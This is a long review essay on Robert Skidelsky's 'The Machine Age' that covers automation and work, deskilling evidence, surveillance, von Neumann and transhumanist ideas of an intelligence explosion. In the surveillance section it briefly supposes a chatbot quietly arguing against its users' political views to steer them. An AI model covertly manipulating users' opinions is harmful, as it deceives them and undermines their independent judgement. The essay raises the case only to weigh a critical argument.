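# Robert Skidelsky's "The Machine Age" (2023): its warnings about work, freedom and survival, and how they were received

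## The book, its author and its central idea

*The Machine Age* (2023), by the British economic historian Robert Skidelsky, is a history of western thinking about machines that ends in a warning. Skidelsky tells three stories, about work, freedom and human survival, and in each a great good and its opposite both come within reach. He blames particular devices less than the habit of treating nature, and then people, as mechanisms that an expert can take apart and improve. The American title, *Mindless: The Human Condition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, may mislead readers a little, since Skidelsky reaches the history of computing only in the last of the book's three parts.

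### Skidelsky and his earlier work

Skidelsky was above all the biographer of John Maynard Keynes, the economist who argued in the 1930s that governments could cure mass unemployment. His three-volume life of Keynes (1983, 1992 and 2000) won five prizes. Skidelsky was born in Harbin, Manchuria, in 1939. The Levy Institute's *In Memoriam* recounts that he came to Keynes while studying the politics of the Great Depression at Oxford. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1978 to 2006 and entered the House of Lords in 1991. He belonged in turn to the Labour, Social Democratic and Conservative parties, then sat from 2001 as a crossbencher, a peer with no party. He died on 15 April 2026, aged 86. *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026), from his old department at Warwick, calls *Mindless* his last book, but the *Robert Skidelsky* page of his agents,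 Peters Fraser + Dunlop, had already announced another, *Keynes for Our Times*, for June 2026.

Skidelsky's concerns in *The Machine Age* go back at least a decade. In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), written with his son Edward, a philosopher, he asked why rich societies keep chasing income when they already have the means for a good life. Two years later, in *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, Skidelsky (2014) reviewed a book by Simon Head that was also called *Mindless*, *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans*. He traced Head's argument to Adam Smith's remarks on the pin factory, where splitting the work into small tasks greatly increased output but, Smith feared, dulled the worker. Skidelsky also wrote a report on how to shorten working hours.

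Skidelsky (2017) raised a more alarming possibility in *Racing the machine*. Economists expect people who lose their jobs to machines to find others, but he doubted that this could continue if robots replace workers altogether instead of moving them elsewhere. Another of his essays, *Will the population become redundant?*, extended the word "redundant" to people who are no longer needed "materially and spiritually". Both senses of redundancy, the loss of a job and the loss of any point in being human, recur throughout the later book.

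Allen Lane published *The Machine Age* in Britain on 2 November 2023, and a Penguin paperback followed a year later. The German edition, translated by Enrico Heinemann, is titled *Werden wir ersetzt?* ("Will we be replaced?"). Skidelsky (2024), on the *Books* page of his website, dates it to April 2024, but dtv's catalogue entry, *Werden wir ersetzt?* (2024), gives 14 March. Sources also disagree about the American edition, *Mindless*. Kirkus Reviews (2024) and one Penguin Random House listing, *Mindless* (2024), give 24 September, but the publisher's own page, Other Press' *Mindless* (2024), gives 8 October. The October date is better because Skidelsky also gives October, and Kirkus posted its review on 2 August, when only the planned date was available.

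### The mechanical philosophy

Skidelsky takes his framework from Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist who announced in 1829 that an "age of machinery" had arrived. People had always used tools and even machines, but on this account machines had begun to set the conditions in which people lived. Skidelsky finds four elements in the new civilisation that Carlyle described.

Skidelsky begins with the mechanical philosophy, the view of the world as a machine, which in earlier centuries usually meant a clock that God had wound up. On this view, human beings are part of the world, so they must be machines too, machines for producing value. It should then be possible to discover laws of human behaviour, as physicists discover laws of motion, and to use them to build a better society. This last step matters most for the rest of the book because it moves from describing people to making plans for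 them.

The new practical or industrial arts, as Carlyle called them, come next. Until the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had mostly tinkered, relying on experience and local knowledge. Afterwards manufacturers applied science to production, and wealth grew as it never had before. The division of labour broke up jobs that one person used to do from start to finish, such as making a pot. Skidelsky extends the point to nations, which specialise in what they trade, and to scholars, who in his view know their own small areas of thought but have no idea how these fit together. Finally, impersonal bureaucracy means obeying rules without regard for persons. The sociologist Max Weber later called the process behind it rationalisation, in which people stop acting from custom or feeling and start fitting means to ends. Traditional officials could intrude only so far into daily life, but Skidelsky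 argues that computer networks have removed that limit and made officials even harder to call to account.

From this he derives an unusual definition of technology as the mechanical philosophy put into practice, which people used to organise work and later the rest of life. A production target or a scheme for scoring employees would count as technology just as much as a loom. The paperback's glossary has a far more ordinary definition, the application of natural science to objects to improve their functions, and Skidelsky does not reconcile the two. The wide definition has a practical purpose, because if technology is a system of ideas rather than a necessity, people can argue with it and choose among its products instead of only adapting to it.

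Treating technology as the mechanical outlook at work also makes the claim that technology is inhuman nearly true by definition, and it is not obvious what anyone learns from that claim about a vaccine or a washing machine. The historian Edgerton objected in his review that this is a book about books, with little about machines. That is a fair description of the method, though perhaps less damaging than he intended, since Skidelsky's real subject is the outlook.

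The same outlook explains his rather awkward relation to Marx. Andrei Rogobete, in a review for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, *‘The Machine Age’ by Robert Skidelsky*, complains that Skidelsky treats technology almost entirely as an instrument of capitalist exploitation. As evidence for this reading, the closing chapter, the "Finale", which Skidelsky reproduced in his web summary, *The Machine Age* (2024), names capitalism as the chief development that made technology self-propelling. Yet he rejects the Marxist remedy because he thinks abolishing capitalism would leave the inhuman element in technology untouched. His main modern example of social engineering is Soviet communism, which hardly fits an account that blames only capitalists.

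Skidelsky distinguishes "inhuman" from "inhumane", a distinction he credits to Carlyle. Life before industry was often inhumane, meaning cruel. Rule by impersonal procedures is inhuman because nobody involved responds to a person as a person, even if nobody is cruel. A society can therefore become kinder and more inhuman at the same time, and evidence that people live longer and eat better answers only the charge that it is inhumane. Skidelsky thinks this split accounts for what he calls the "torment of modernity". The distinction is useful, but it makes his complaint hard to test, because most of what historians can count, such as wages or infant deaths, shows whether a society is inhumane rather than whether it is inhuman.

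He also claims that the split is peculiar to the West, which exported it "by western science and western guns". But his own prologue shows that the wish to make artificial beings is not peculiar to the West. He retells a Chinese tale, which he dates to the fifth century BC, about an artificer called Yen Shih who presented King Mu with a figure that sang, posed and finally winked at the ladies of the court. The claim therefore has to be narrower, that other civilisations dreamed of automata but only Europeans combined that dream with a science of nature and then with a science of society. Establishing even that would require a careful comparison with China, India and the Islamic world, and Skidelsky offers only "the briefest sketch" of non-western history.

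Skidelsky places the sketch in chapter 17 in the web summary and in his *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024), but in chapter 5 in the Penguin paperback. The paperback is more likely to be right, because the Miami text has a stray "OMIT" in the middle of a paragraph, which suggests that he was posting from a working draft. Chapter 5 is also in the part of the book on the rise of machine civilisation, where such a comparison would naturally go.

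### Three parts and three stories

The book has a prologue on "robotic hype", followed by seventeen chapters in three parts. The titles and chapter numbers come from CEME, and the promises and threats are those Skidelsky sets out in his preface and in Miami.

| Part | Chapters | Main story | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Mechanisation of Work | 1–7 | Work | Freedom from toil | Uselessness |
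| The Quest for Perfection | 8–13 | Freedom | Freedom from dogma and ignorance | Control by algorithm |
| Towards Apocalypse | 14–17 | Survival | Freedom from natural disaster and disease | Man-made extinction |

The story of work starts from a 1930 essay in which Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would work three hours a day. Skidelsky set out to update that prediction, and the other two stories grew out of what he thought Keynes had overlooked. Keynes assumed that people who no longer had to work would be free. Skidelsky replies that the methods that made factories efficient could also be used to organise people's time outside them.

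Skidelsky traces the story of freedom back to the printing press. The promise is that each fall in the cost of information adds to human freedom, but the same techniques let governments and companies watch people more closely. He compares this to Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because an unseen governor may be watching. In the story of survival, he sets medicine and longer life against nuclear war, global warming, engineered pandemics and dependence on computer networks. He admits that talk of machines promising or threatening anything is a figure of speech. In *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, Skidelsky (2023) wrote, "It's those who turn on the switches", and added that they may soon lose control of what they have made.

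The book's parts and stories do not line up as neatly as the table implies. The penultimate chapter is in the part on apocalypse, but its title is "liberation versus entrapment", as Bardalai (2024) notes in *The Machine Age*, a review for the Society of Professional Economists. Skidelsky's preface assigns that question to the story of freedom.

In the prologue, Skidelsky describes how Egyptian priests made a statue of the god Re speak through a tube that ran from its mouth to a hidden man. The priests drew their authority from the worshippers' ignorance of how the trick worked. He thinks people who use computers without understanding them are in much the same position with respect to those who control the machines. The comparison works well for dependence but less well for fraud, because today's machines, unlike the statue, do much of what their makers advertise.

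### The dream of perfection

In Part II, on the quest for perfection, Skidelsky explains how a theory about clocks and planets became a programme for improving people. He starts with Plato, who imagined an ideal republic under rulers wise enough to arrange everything for the good. Christianity challenged this ideal. According to St Augustine's doctrine of original sin, every human being inherits a corrupted will that no constitution can cure, so one may restrain people and hope for grace, but one cannot build paradise on earth.

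Skidelsky argues that in the eighteenth century, Enlightenment thinkers stopped trying to correct particular abuses and began to design societies in which such faults could not arise. This also changed the nature of control, because a ruler who believes he can perfect his subjects, and not just make them obey, has a reason to work on their habits and desires too. Skidelsky calls people with this ambition "engineers of the soul". In his account, they succeed when people adopt the rules as their own and obey because the instructions sound so reasonable. In the Finale, he adds that the heirs of Francis Bacon took the motto "knowledge is power" to mean that power should belong to those capable of knowledge, which left everyone else in the position of children.

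This is too simple as an account of the whole Enlightenment. Skidelsky describes its project as straightening "the crooked timber" of humanity, but the phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, himself a leading Enlightenment philosopher, who argued that nothing entirely straight could be made from such wood. The thesis fits the period's planners and system-builders better than its sceptics.

In a chapter called "The Devil in the Machine", Skidelsky describes how writers began to see technology as a disruptive force at the end of the century. He then turns to the Romantics, above all the German ones, who rebelled in the name of authenticity against the picture of man as a calculating machine. But he argues that their revolt fed a nationalism that set German "culture" against the "civilisation" of universal science, and that it ended in the barbarism of the Nazis. In the Finale he even says that this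 conflict provoked both world wars. That is a lot to attribute to a quarrel about ideas, and he gives the whole chain of causes in a few sentences, which are unlikely to persuade a historian who explains 1914 by alliances, mobilisation plans and imperial rivalry.

By the early twentieth century the utopias had turned into the dystopias of Yevgeny Zamyatin, Aldous Huxley and George Orwell. Skidelsky interprets artificial intelligence as the next attempt to achieve the old dream of perfection. In his view, wars and tyrannies had discredited that dream, so its supporters looked for something better than human intelligence to carry it out.

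Skidelsky can imagine five futures. Optimists, among whom he counts Marx and Keynes, expect machines to take over drudgery and free the mind for higher things. Others are hopeful on the condition that socialism replaces capitalism, or that engineers build superintelligent machines (able to outdo people at virtually every mental task) with a superior morality. The third future is the spiritual extinction Huxley feared, in which drugs and conditioning teach people to enjoy their servitude. The fourth is physical catastrophe, which may come from a weapon or simply from a breakdown, as in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people have forgotten how to live without the system that feeds them. The fifth comes from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), whose narrator asks the reformers of mankind how they know that such a reform is possible and, if it is, why anyone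 should want it.

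## The warning about work and skills

Keynes (1930) made the best-known hopeful forecast that machines will take over drudgery, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. Writing during the slump, he told his readers that they were suffering from growing pains rather than old age. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times within a century, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. People would then have to share out the little work that remained, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". Before then, some would lose their jobs because inventors would find ways of saving labour faster than anyone found new uses for it. Keynes called this technological unemployment and thought it would be temporary.

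In his preface, Skidelsky compares Keynes's forecast with what happened. Since 1930, average real income per head in rich countries has risen from about $5,000 to $25,000, in 1990 dollars, while the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people produce five times as much in four-fifths of the time, so output per hour is 6.25 times what it was (5 ÷ 0.8). Someone content with the income of 1930 could earn it in 8 hours a week (50 ÷ 6.25), and Keynes's fifteen hours would earn nearly twice that income. In his Miami talk, Skidelsky called people "five times more efficient", which leaves out the shorter week.

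The calculation is only illustrative, because income per head is an average that includes children and pensioners, whereas the 40 hours apply to full-time workers. If a larger share of the population works than in 1930, some of the extra income comes from extra workers, and 8 hours is too few. Longer holidays and part-time work have the opposite effect. Some of the income also goes to property owners rather than to workers as wages. But it is hard to think of a correction that would raise 8 hours to 40, and Skidelsky is right that something other than productivity kept people at work.

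### Three errors in Keynes

Skidelsky first blames insatiability. Needs can be met, but wants grow with income, partly because people want what their neighbours have and partly because of advertising. The gains from machinery therefore go into more goods rather than more free time. Skidelsky was wrong to say in Miami that Keynes "ignored the phenomenon of relative wants"; it would be fairer to say that Keynes underrated it. Keynes separated absolute needs, such as food, from the needs people feel only because meeting them would lift them above others. He admitted that the latter "may indeed be insatiable", but he based his forecast on absolute needs alone.

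Skidelsky is also unsure how far insatiability is natural. In the book he calls it both natural and deliberately created, but in *Will the population become redundant?* he wrote that universal insatiability was "still in the future" in the late Middle Ages. If commerce created it, a different society might end it, and Keynes's short working week could still come, though late.

The next error concerns work itself. Economists usually treat work as a "disutility", something people put up with for the income. Skidelsky thinks it is both a curse and a condition of a meaningful life, so people may resist losing their jobs even if they are compensated. Here too he is rather hard on Keynes, who expected everybody to need some work to be contented and feared a general "nervous breakdown" when it ran out. Keynes's example was the wives of the rich, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing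 to replace them. He chose three hours a day partly because he thought it would satisfy most people's need to work.

Skidelsky's third charge, that Keynes wrote as if the gains would spread to ever larger groups of people but named no mechanism that would spread them, is the strongest. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman reaches the same conclusion from American data in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). The full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. Pay explains that timing more easily than a taste for goods or enjoyment of office life. The average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973 but was only $20.13 in 2013, even though output per head kept growing, so most families could no longer cut their hours without cutting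 their spending.

This does not entirely rule out insatiable wants as an explanation, and Friedman still gives them a smaller role. American workers received large pay rises between 1930 and 1970, and they took most of the gain as goods rather than leisure.

Skidelsky (2019) had himself stressed pay and bargaining in *How to achieve shorter working hours*. According to a summary by his publisher, the Progressive Economy Forum, he argued that hours stopped falling in the 1980s because full employment, high investment, rising real wages and strong unions had stopped reinforcing one another. His proposal for a 35-hour week in the public sector within ten years was practical and surprisingly optimistic compared with the book.

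### Ricardo and the weavers

The usual reassurance is that workers displaced by machines find other, eventually better, work. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, believed this until about 1820. He then added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the 1821 edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and used an example to explain why he had changed his mind.

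In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he sets half the workers to build a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before and still takes his £2,000 profit, but he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half the previous amount. Ricardo called the workers this money no longer supports "redundant", a word Skidelsky also uses.

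In *Age Against the Machine*, an article about his book, Skidelsky (2023) quotes Ricardo's remark that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to labourers, and asks for a long pause before machines take over the future. Ricardo acknowledged the harm but did not call for a pause. He thought that inventions usually arrive gradually, that cheaper goods let owners save more and hire again, and that a state which discouraged machinery would drive capital abroad.

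The Luddites have a similar place in Skidelsky's argument. In the same article he describes them as handloom weavers who began to smash power looms in 1811. The first Luddites were stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire who broke knitting frames, and croppers and weavers further north joined later. They were skilled workers, and Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* lists shearing frames as well as mechanical looms among their targets. Skidelsky explains their aims better in *Death machines*. He says they argued "the case for skill against cheapness", and that the most thoughtful of them saw that lower wages would also leave businesses with fewer customers. He grants that they were wrong on many points.

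The weavers' wages support his argument. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Yet machines had made the same trade prosperous a generation earlier. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century but only about 300 by 1795, and the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, many of them former spinners. Once power looms arrived, the weavers had no comparable trade to enter.

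Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. A machine can raise output per worker while reducing what one more worker would add, which is what employers pay for. Wages therefore rise only if automation also creates new tasks for people or enough hiring in related trades, and workers need the power to claim a share of the gains. British workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. By their account, prosperity spread widely only after about 1850.

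Skidelsky uses this history to attack the word "transition". The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023) reports his claim that past transitions took up to a century, which is no comfort to a steelworker who has just lost his job. Britain's transition seems to have taken closer to half a century, and in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* Skidelsky (2019) had quoted an estimate of "decades, not years". His point still holds for these shorter periods, because even thirty years is most of a working life.

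### Lovely jobs, lousy jobs and upskilling

Upskilling, or retraining people for tasks that machines cannot yet do, is supposed to shorten the transition. Skidelsky's column *The AI road to serfdom?* in The Jordan Times describes the view of the labour market behind this policy. According to the MIT economist David Autor, automation replaces routine work, mostly in the middle of the skill range, complements non-routine work at the top, and changes jobs at the bottom little. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning of the London School of Economics called the result "lovely" and "lousy" jobs. On this view, governments have to train as many people as possible for the lovely ones.

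Skidelsky thinks that most people will lose skills. CEME's reviewer says the book's sixth chapter describes growing pressure towards downskilling, and Bardalai quotes Skidelsky's phrase for modern employment, "a world of lost skills". Skidelsky also complains that calming people's fears of automation has become a large part of "business apologetics". The Spectator's reviewer points out that the advice to learn to code has aged badly now that ChatGPT can write the code.

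Skidelsky's deeper complaint is about what people are training for. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who died in 1915, wanted managers to replace "the judgement of the individual workman" with rules. Cloud Y (2026), in *We Are Not Machines Book Review*, quotes his demand that managers tell workers what to do, how to do it and "the exact time to be allowed for doing it". This applied the mechanical philosophy to factory work, and Taylor thought it would end social conflict as well as waste. O'Connell (2023), in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, quotes Skidelsky on where this leads. Once people behave like robots for nine-tenths of their time, their employers can get rid of the last tenth by giving robots emotional and ethical intelligence, or by removing the humanness that makes people inefficient.

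Training people to keep up with a machine may therefore prepare them to be replaced by one. In *Racing the machine*, Skidelsky objected that the enthusiasts confuse doing a thing more efficiently with doing it better. This seems right about a warehouse picker, but less convincing about an accountant who learns to use a spreadsheet and has more time to advise clients. The passages that reviewers quote give no way to tell in advance which of these two kinds of training a course offers.

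The enthusiasts' favourite example of machines helping people is chess, which Skidelsky recounts in *Age Against the Machine*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it "then turned out" that people and computers together could beat either alone. That was true for a time. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described a 2005 tournament in which two American amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated grandmasters who also had computers.

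Computers have since improved so much that the example is no longer reassuring. Silver and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, gave their program AlphaZero only the rules and let it practise against itself. It then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The match did not test teams of humans and computers, but in correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which leaves very little for the human partner to add. Skidelsky's case would have been stronger if he had challenged the enthusiasts' example instead of repeating it.

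### Whether work has to get worse

Skidelsky sides with the social scientists who link work with value, against the economists who call it a disutility. Bardalai sees a tension between this view and Skidelsky's argument that jobs are getting worse. If they are, more people will come to see work as only a burden, and Keynes's short working week will look attractive again, at least to people with bad jobs and enough money.

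Skidelsky could answer that people resent bad work because they know that work can be good. That would support his view of what work ought to be, but not the prediction that people will cling to whatever jobs they have. He needs to say more clearly which jobs would be worth defending.

In *We Are Not Machines* (2026), the *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor agrees with much of Skidelsky's diagnosis, but she does not think the outcome is settled. She told Gelin (2026), in *AI kan göra oss till maskiner på jobbet* ("AI can turn us into machines at work"), that she worries less about mass unemployment than about workers gradually losing autonomy. She once hoped that robots would take over the worst jobs. The Spectator's *Will robots simply bore us to extinction?* (2026) describes a new Amazon warehouse near Birmingham where robots bring the shelves to the workers, who no longer have to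 walk. One light shows them what to pick and another where to put it. When O'Connor tried the job, she did not have to make "a single decision".

The same can happen to skilled work. In an interview, Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), O'Connor describes Petr, a Czech subtitler. He told her that English has one word for "you" and Czech has two, so a translator must judge when two characters have become close enough to switch to the informal one. He enjoyed making these judgements and finding equivalents for jokes. Most of his clients now send him an AI draft to correct. He still has his job, so an employment survey would show no change, but he has lost most of what he liked about it.

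O'Connor's best evidence for choice comes from a Swedish mine run by Boliden. Yang (2026), a Labour MP, describes it in her review, *Reframing the debate from a binary discussion of winners and losers*. Union representatives on Boliden's board agreed to self-driving trucks on condition that the company did not use the new systems for excessive surveillance. Boliden also had its software supplier redesign the technology. A union official praised the doubling of productivity that followed.

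The mine shows that the same kind of machine can be introduced on different terms, and that those terms depend on the bargaining power that Acemoglu and Johnson found missing in the 1810s. It is only one mine, in a country with strong unions, so it cannot show what a call-centre worker in Manila could obtain. The example counts against Skidelsky's pessimism more than against his analysis, since he too blames the distribution of power for the long working week.

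### Evidence on jobs and skills

In Miami Skidelsky cited predictions that 50 or 60 per cent of all jobs are at risk within twenty years, and added that if robots could do everything more cheaply, "Redundancy will be universal." Jobs at risk may not be lost, however, and in *Age Against the Machine* Skidelsky had written that technological unemployment was so far minimal. Even in the most dramatic forecasts that Gelin mentions, AI affects a third of office jobs, which means that the tasks may change greatly, not that the jobs will disappear.

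Bardalai finds Skidelsky persuasive when he argues that low unemployment in rich countries does not prove such fears groundless. Workers can keep their jobs, or find new ones, and still end up worse off. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. This fits Skidelsky's prediction of lousier jobs much better than his talk of universal redundancy.

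Other evidence concerns what machines can do, whether or not anyone has lost a job to them. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. This low score is a poor guide to which skills will stay safe, because it is more than a year old and AI systems have improved quickly since.

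O'Connor told Gelin that programmers see their own tasks automated fairly easily and wrongly assume that every other job will go the same way, although most educated work depends on tacit knowledge gained through experience. The index cannot resolve that question, because it measures performance on finished projects and not whole jobs. It also cannot predict how many freelancers clients will stop hiring.

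The clearest evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that doctors later did without it. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

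These were experienced specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop appeared within about three months. Their skills declined as Skidelsky's phrase about lost skills would suggest, though in a good job rather than a lousy one. But this was an observational study of 19 doctors, and the two groups of patients, or the doctors' workloads, may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. They also did not test whether the skill returns with practice, which matters to a hospital deciding how often its doctors should work without the AI.

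## The warnings about surveillance and superintelligent machines

Taylor's managers could time workers only in the factory. Skidelsky's warning about freedom is that computers have since extended this kind of supervision to the rest of life, so people freed from work will still be controlled. Bardalai quotes Skidelsky's view that information technology tends above all to reduce people until they are "controllable by automatic machinery".

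### The Panopticon

Bentham designed the Panopticon in 1786 as a ring of cells around a watchtower. The governor could shine a light from the tower into the cells, but no prisoner could see him. Since prisoners never knew whether the governor was watching, they had to behave as if he always was, and the prison would need hardly any guards. Skidelsky calls this "asymmetric information", because the governor knows all about the prisoners while they cannot see him. Bentham hoped to run schools, hospitals and workplaces in the same way.

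Skidelsky thinks that electronic tracking and face and voice recognition have now replaced the watchtower. He says that we enter this prison voluntarily, but he gives different reasons. In his web summary, people walk in "oblivious to its snares", while in the paperback they enter because it promises "freedom from external coercion". In his Big Issue article, *Machines made the modern world*, computers slot us into the system "willingly or not", because we need them to shop and bank. People can't agree to tracking they don't know about, and they have little choice if they can't bank without it. Dependence is the best of the three explanations because it also accounts for Skidelsky's claim that people find it hard to get out again, but it makes "voluntarily" the wrong word.

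He also came to make a stronger claim about what happens inside. According to the web summary, platforms and governments choose what reaches us through our devices while they collect data about our tastes, and it is "moot" who gets the better of the bargain. In the paperback, they can hope to control our "habits, thoughts, and tastes", and in Miami Skidelsky named Orwellian thought control as the threat. The comparison with Bentham is weaker here, because a prison governor wants the inmates to suspect that he is watching, which keeps them in order, while a company that uses someone's browsing history to steer his opinions does better if he suspects nothing.

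A company that wants to steer opinions unnoticed may not be able to. Suppose one chatbot quietly argued against its users' political views for some weeks, while another argued with people openly. If the open arguments changed more minds, a persuasive adviser would be a greater danger to independent thought than a hidden one. That would be closer to a different remark in Skidelsky's introduction, that we would obey Big Brother because he talked to us "in an irresistibly rational way".

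### The state and the platforms

Luka Murphy's *Catholic Herald* review, *'The Machine Age'* (2024), explains that in Skidelsky's account, states keep surveillance systems going to prevent threats to their security, and companies do so to sell the data. Skidelsky fears the state more. O'Connell quotes him calling it "a much more powerful and sinister agent of surveillance" than the platforms, and harder to break up or regulate. Governments have always spied, and Skidelsky argued in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* that technology perfects spying systems rather than creating them.

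The obvious argument for this ranking is that a company can close someone's account but a state can arrest him. In *Humans and Machines*, a text based on several of his later talks, Skidelsky gives an example from his own family. Soon after Parliament banned the group Palestine Action under terrorism law, police arrested his daughter-in-law's 75-year-old mother at a related protest and held her overnight. He saw an "Orwellian creep" in Britain, though he did not think it had become a fully Orwellian state. The example shows what a state can do to protesters, but police hardly need digital tracking to arrest someone at a public demonstration.

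O'Connell complains about how Skidelsky treats the main rival view, which Shoshana Zuboff set out in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argued that companies take records of people's behaviour as free raw material and sell predictions of what they will do next. Skidelsky introduces her theory through another writer's summary in the *London Review of Books*, then dismisses it in a few sentences as Marxist, arguing that it makes the state an agent of capitalism.

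The complaint is fair, because Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as a rogue form of capitalism and wants democratic governments to legislate against it, which doesn't fit the view that governments only serve capital. Her theory also bears on Skidelsky's ranking, because a state that wants to watch people can get much of the data it needs from companies that have already collected it.

Skidelsky later came close to accepting this. In his lecture *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?* at the Brompton Oratory in London, Skidelsky (2024) called the debate over which kind of surveillance is worse largely "a sham battle", since business and the state use the same technology and usually cooperate. This view is more convincing than the book's position.

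The Spectator's reviewer objects to Skidelsky's belief that "banks and states" are phasing out cash to watch spending more closely. The reviewer thinks it more likely that the trend sped up in the pandemic because people did not want to touch cash that might carry the virus. That explains the acceleration but not the earlier decline, for which the convenience of cards is an obvious cause. Skidelsky's warning does not require banks and states to conspire, however. He warns in his preface that surveillance may creep up on us "unobserved, and even unintended", and a card payment leaves a record whatever the bank's motives.

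### Von Neumann as a modern Frankenstein

Skidelsky made his fullest argument about superintelligence in a lecture at Bard College, New York, in November 2024. *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (Skidelsky, 2024) describes three Frankensteins who set out to create gods but created monsters instead. The first is Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein, who hopes to banish disease until his hunger for power over nature takes control of him. The second is the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann (1903–57), who worked on game theory, the computer and the atomic bomb. Today's transhumanists are the third.

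In Skidelsky's account, von Neumann at first hoped that mathematics would save people from their own irrationality. David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, wanted to base all of mathematics on a finite set of axioms and prove that they could never lead to a contradiction. Von Neumann thought that a logic of society could have equally firm foundations. In 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's programme could not succeed with his incompleteness theorem, which Skidelsky summarises as the claim that no formal system can be both complete and consistent.

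That is too broad. The theorem applies only to consistent systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Any such system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, but some simpler systems are both complete and consistent. The theorem also does not show that experts cannot plan a society, because planning does not require a complete theory of arithmetic.

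After this defeat, Skidelsky says, von Neumann turned his mathematics to weapons. He advocated a surprise attack on the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and he promised the American military a computer, the MANIAC, that could do the calculations for a hydrogen bomb. He also wanted to use the computer to develop new kinds of life. Skidelsky sees him as a Frankenstein because he was willing to accept evil as a means to good. Von Neumann thought it "unethical" for scientists not to do what they knew was feasible, however terrible the consequences.

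The evidence for this portrait is rather weak. Skidelsky takes several of the quotations from Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023), a novel he describes only as a book about von Neumann. The remark about feasibility does not depend on Labatut, because O'Connell found a version of it in *The Machine Age*, which Skidelsky wrote before he had the novel. "For progress there is no cure" is also genuine, but it comes from a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which von Neumann added that whatever safety was possible lay in day-to-day judgement. He was less reckless there than Skidelsky makes him seem. Skidelsky concedes that von Neumann, had he lived, could have claimed that his computer and the threat of mutual destruction had prevented a nuclear war for some seventy years.

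### From utilitarianism to a machine god

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Skidelsky describes modern transhumanists as billionaires, scientists and philosophers who want superintelligent machines to save humanity from itself, and he names the philosophers William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord as their leading figures. He does not distinguish transhumanism from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, or from effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

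A person can hold any of these views without the others. Skidelsky confuses them even when quoting the philosopher Émile Torres. He reports that Torres considers transhumanism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", but the essay he cites is called *Against Longtermism*.

As Skidelsky reconstructs it, the transhumanists' reasoning starts with utilitarianism. Under this theory, an act is right if it has the best consequences for utility, roughly people's well-being, and no means are ruled out in advance. Everyone's utility counts equally, including that of people who do not exist yet. If 8 billion people are alive now and 8 trillion are still to come, the living are only about a thousandth of the people whose utility counts.

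Skidelsky says the transhumanists then equate the utility of the universe with its intelligence, meaning its capacity for creating value. Machines could have far more of this capacity than people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine slightly better than people at everything could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would produce minds that needed neither bodies nor the earth and could spread through space for millions of years. By this point in the argument, actual people matter only as a means to that future.

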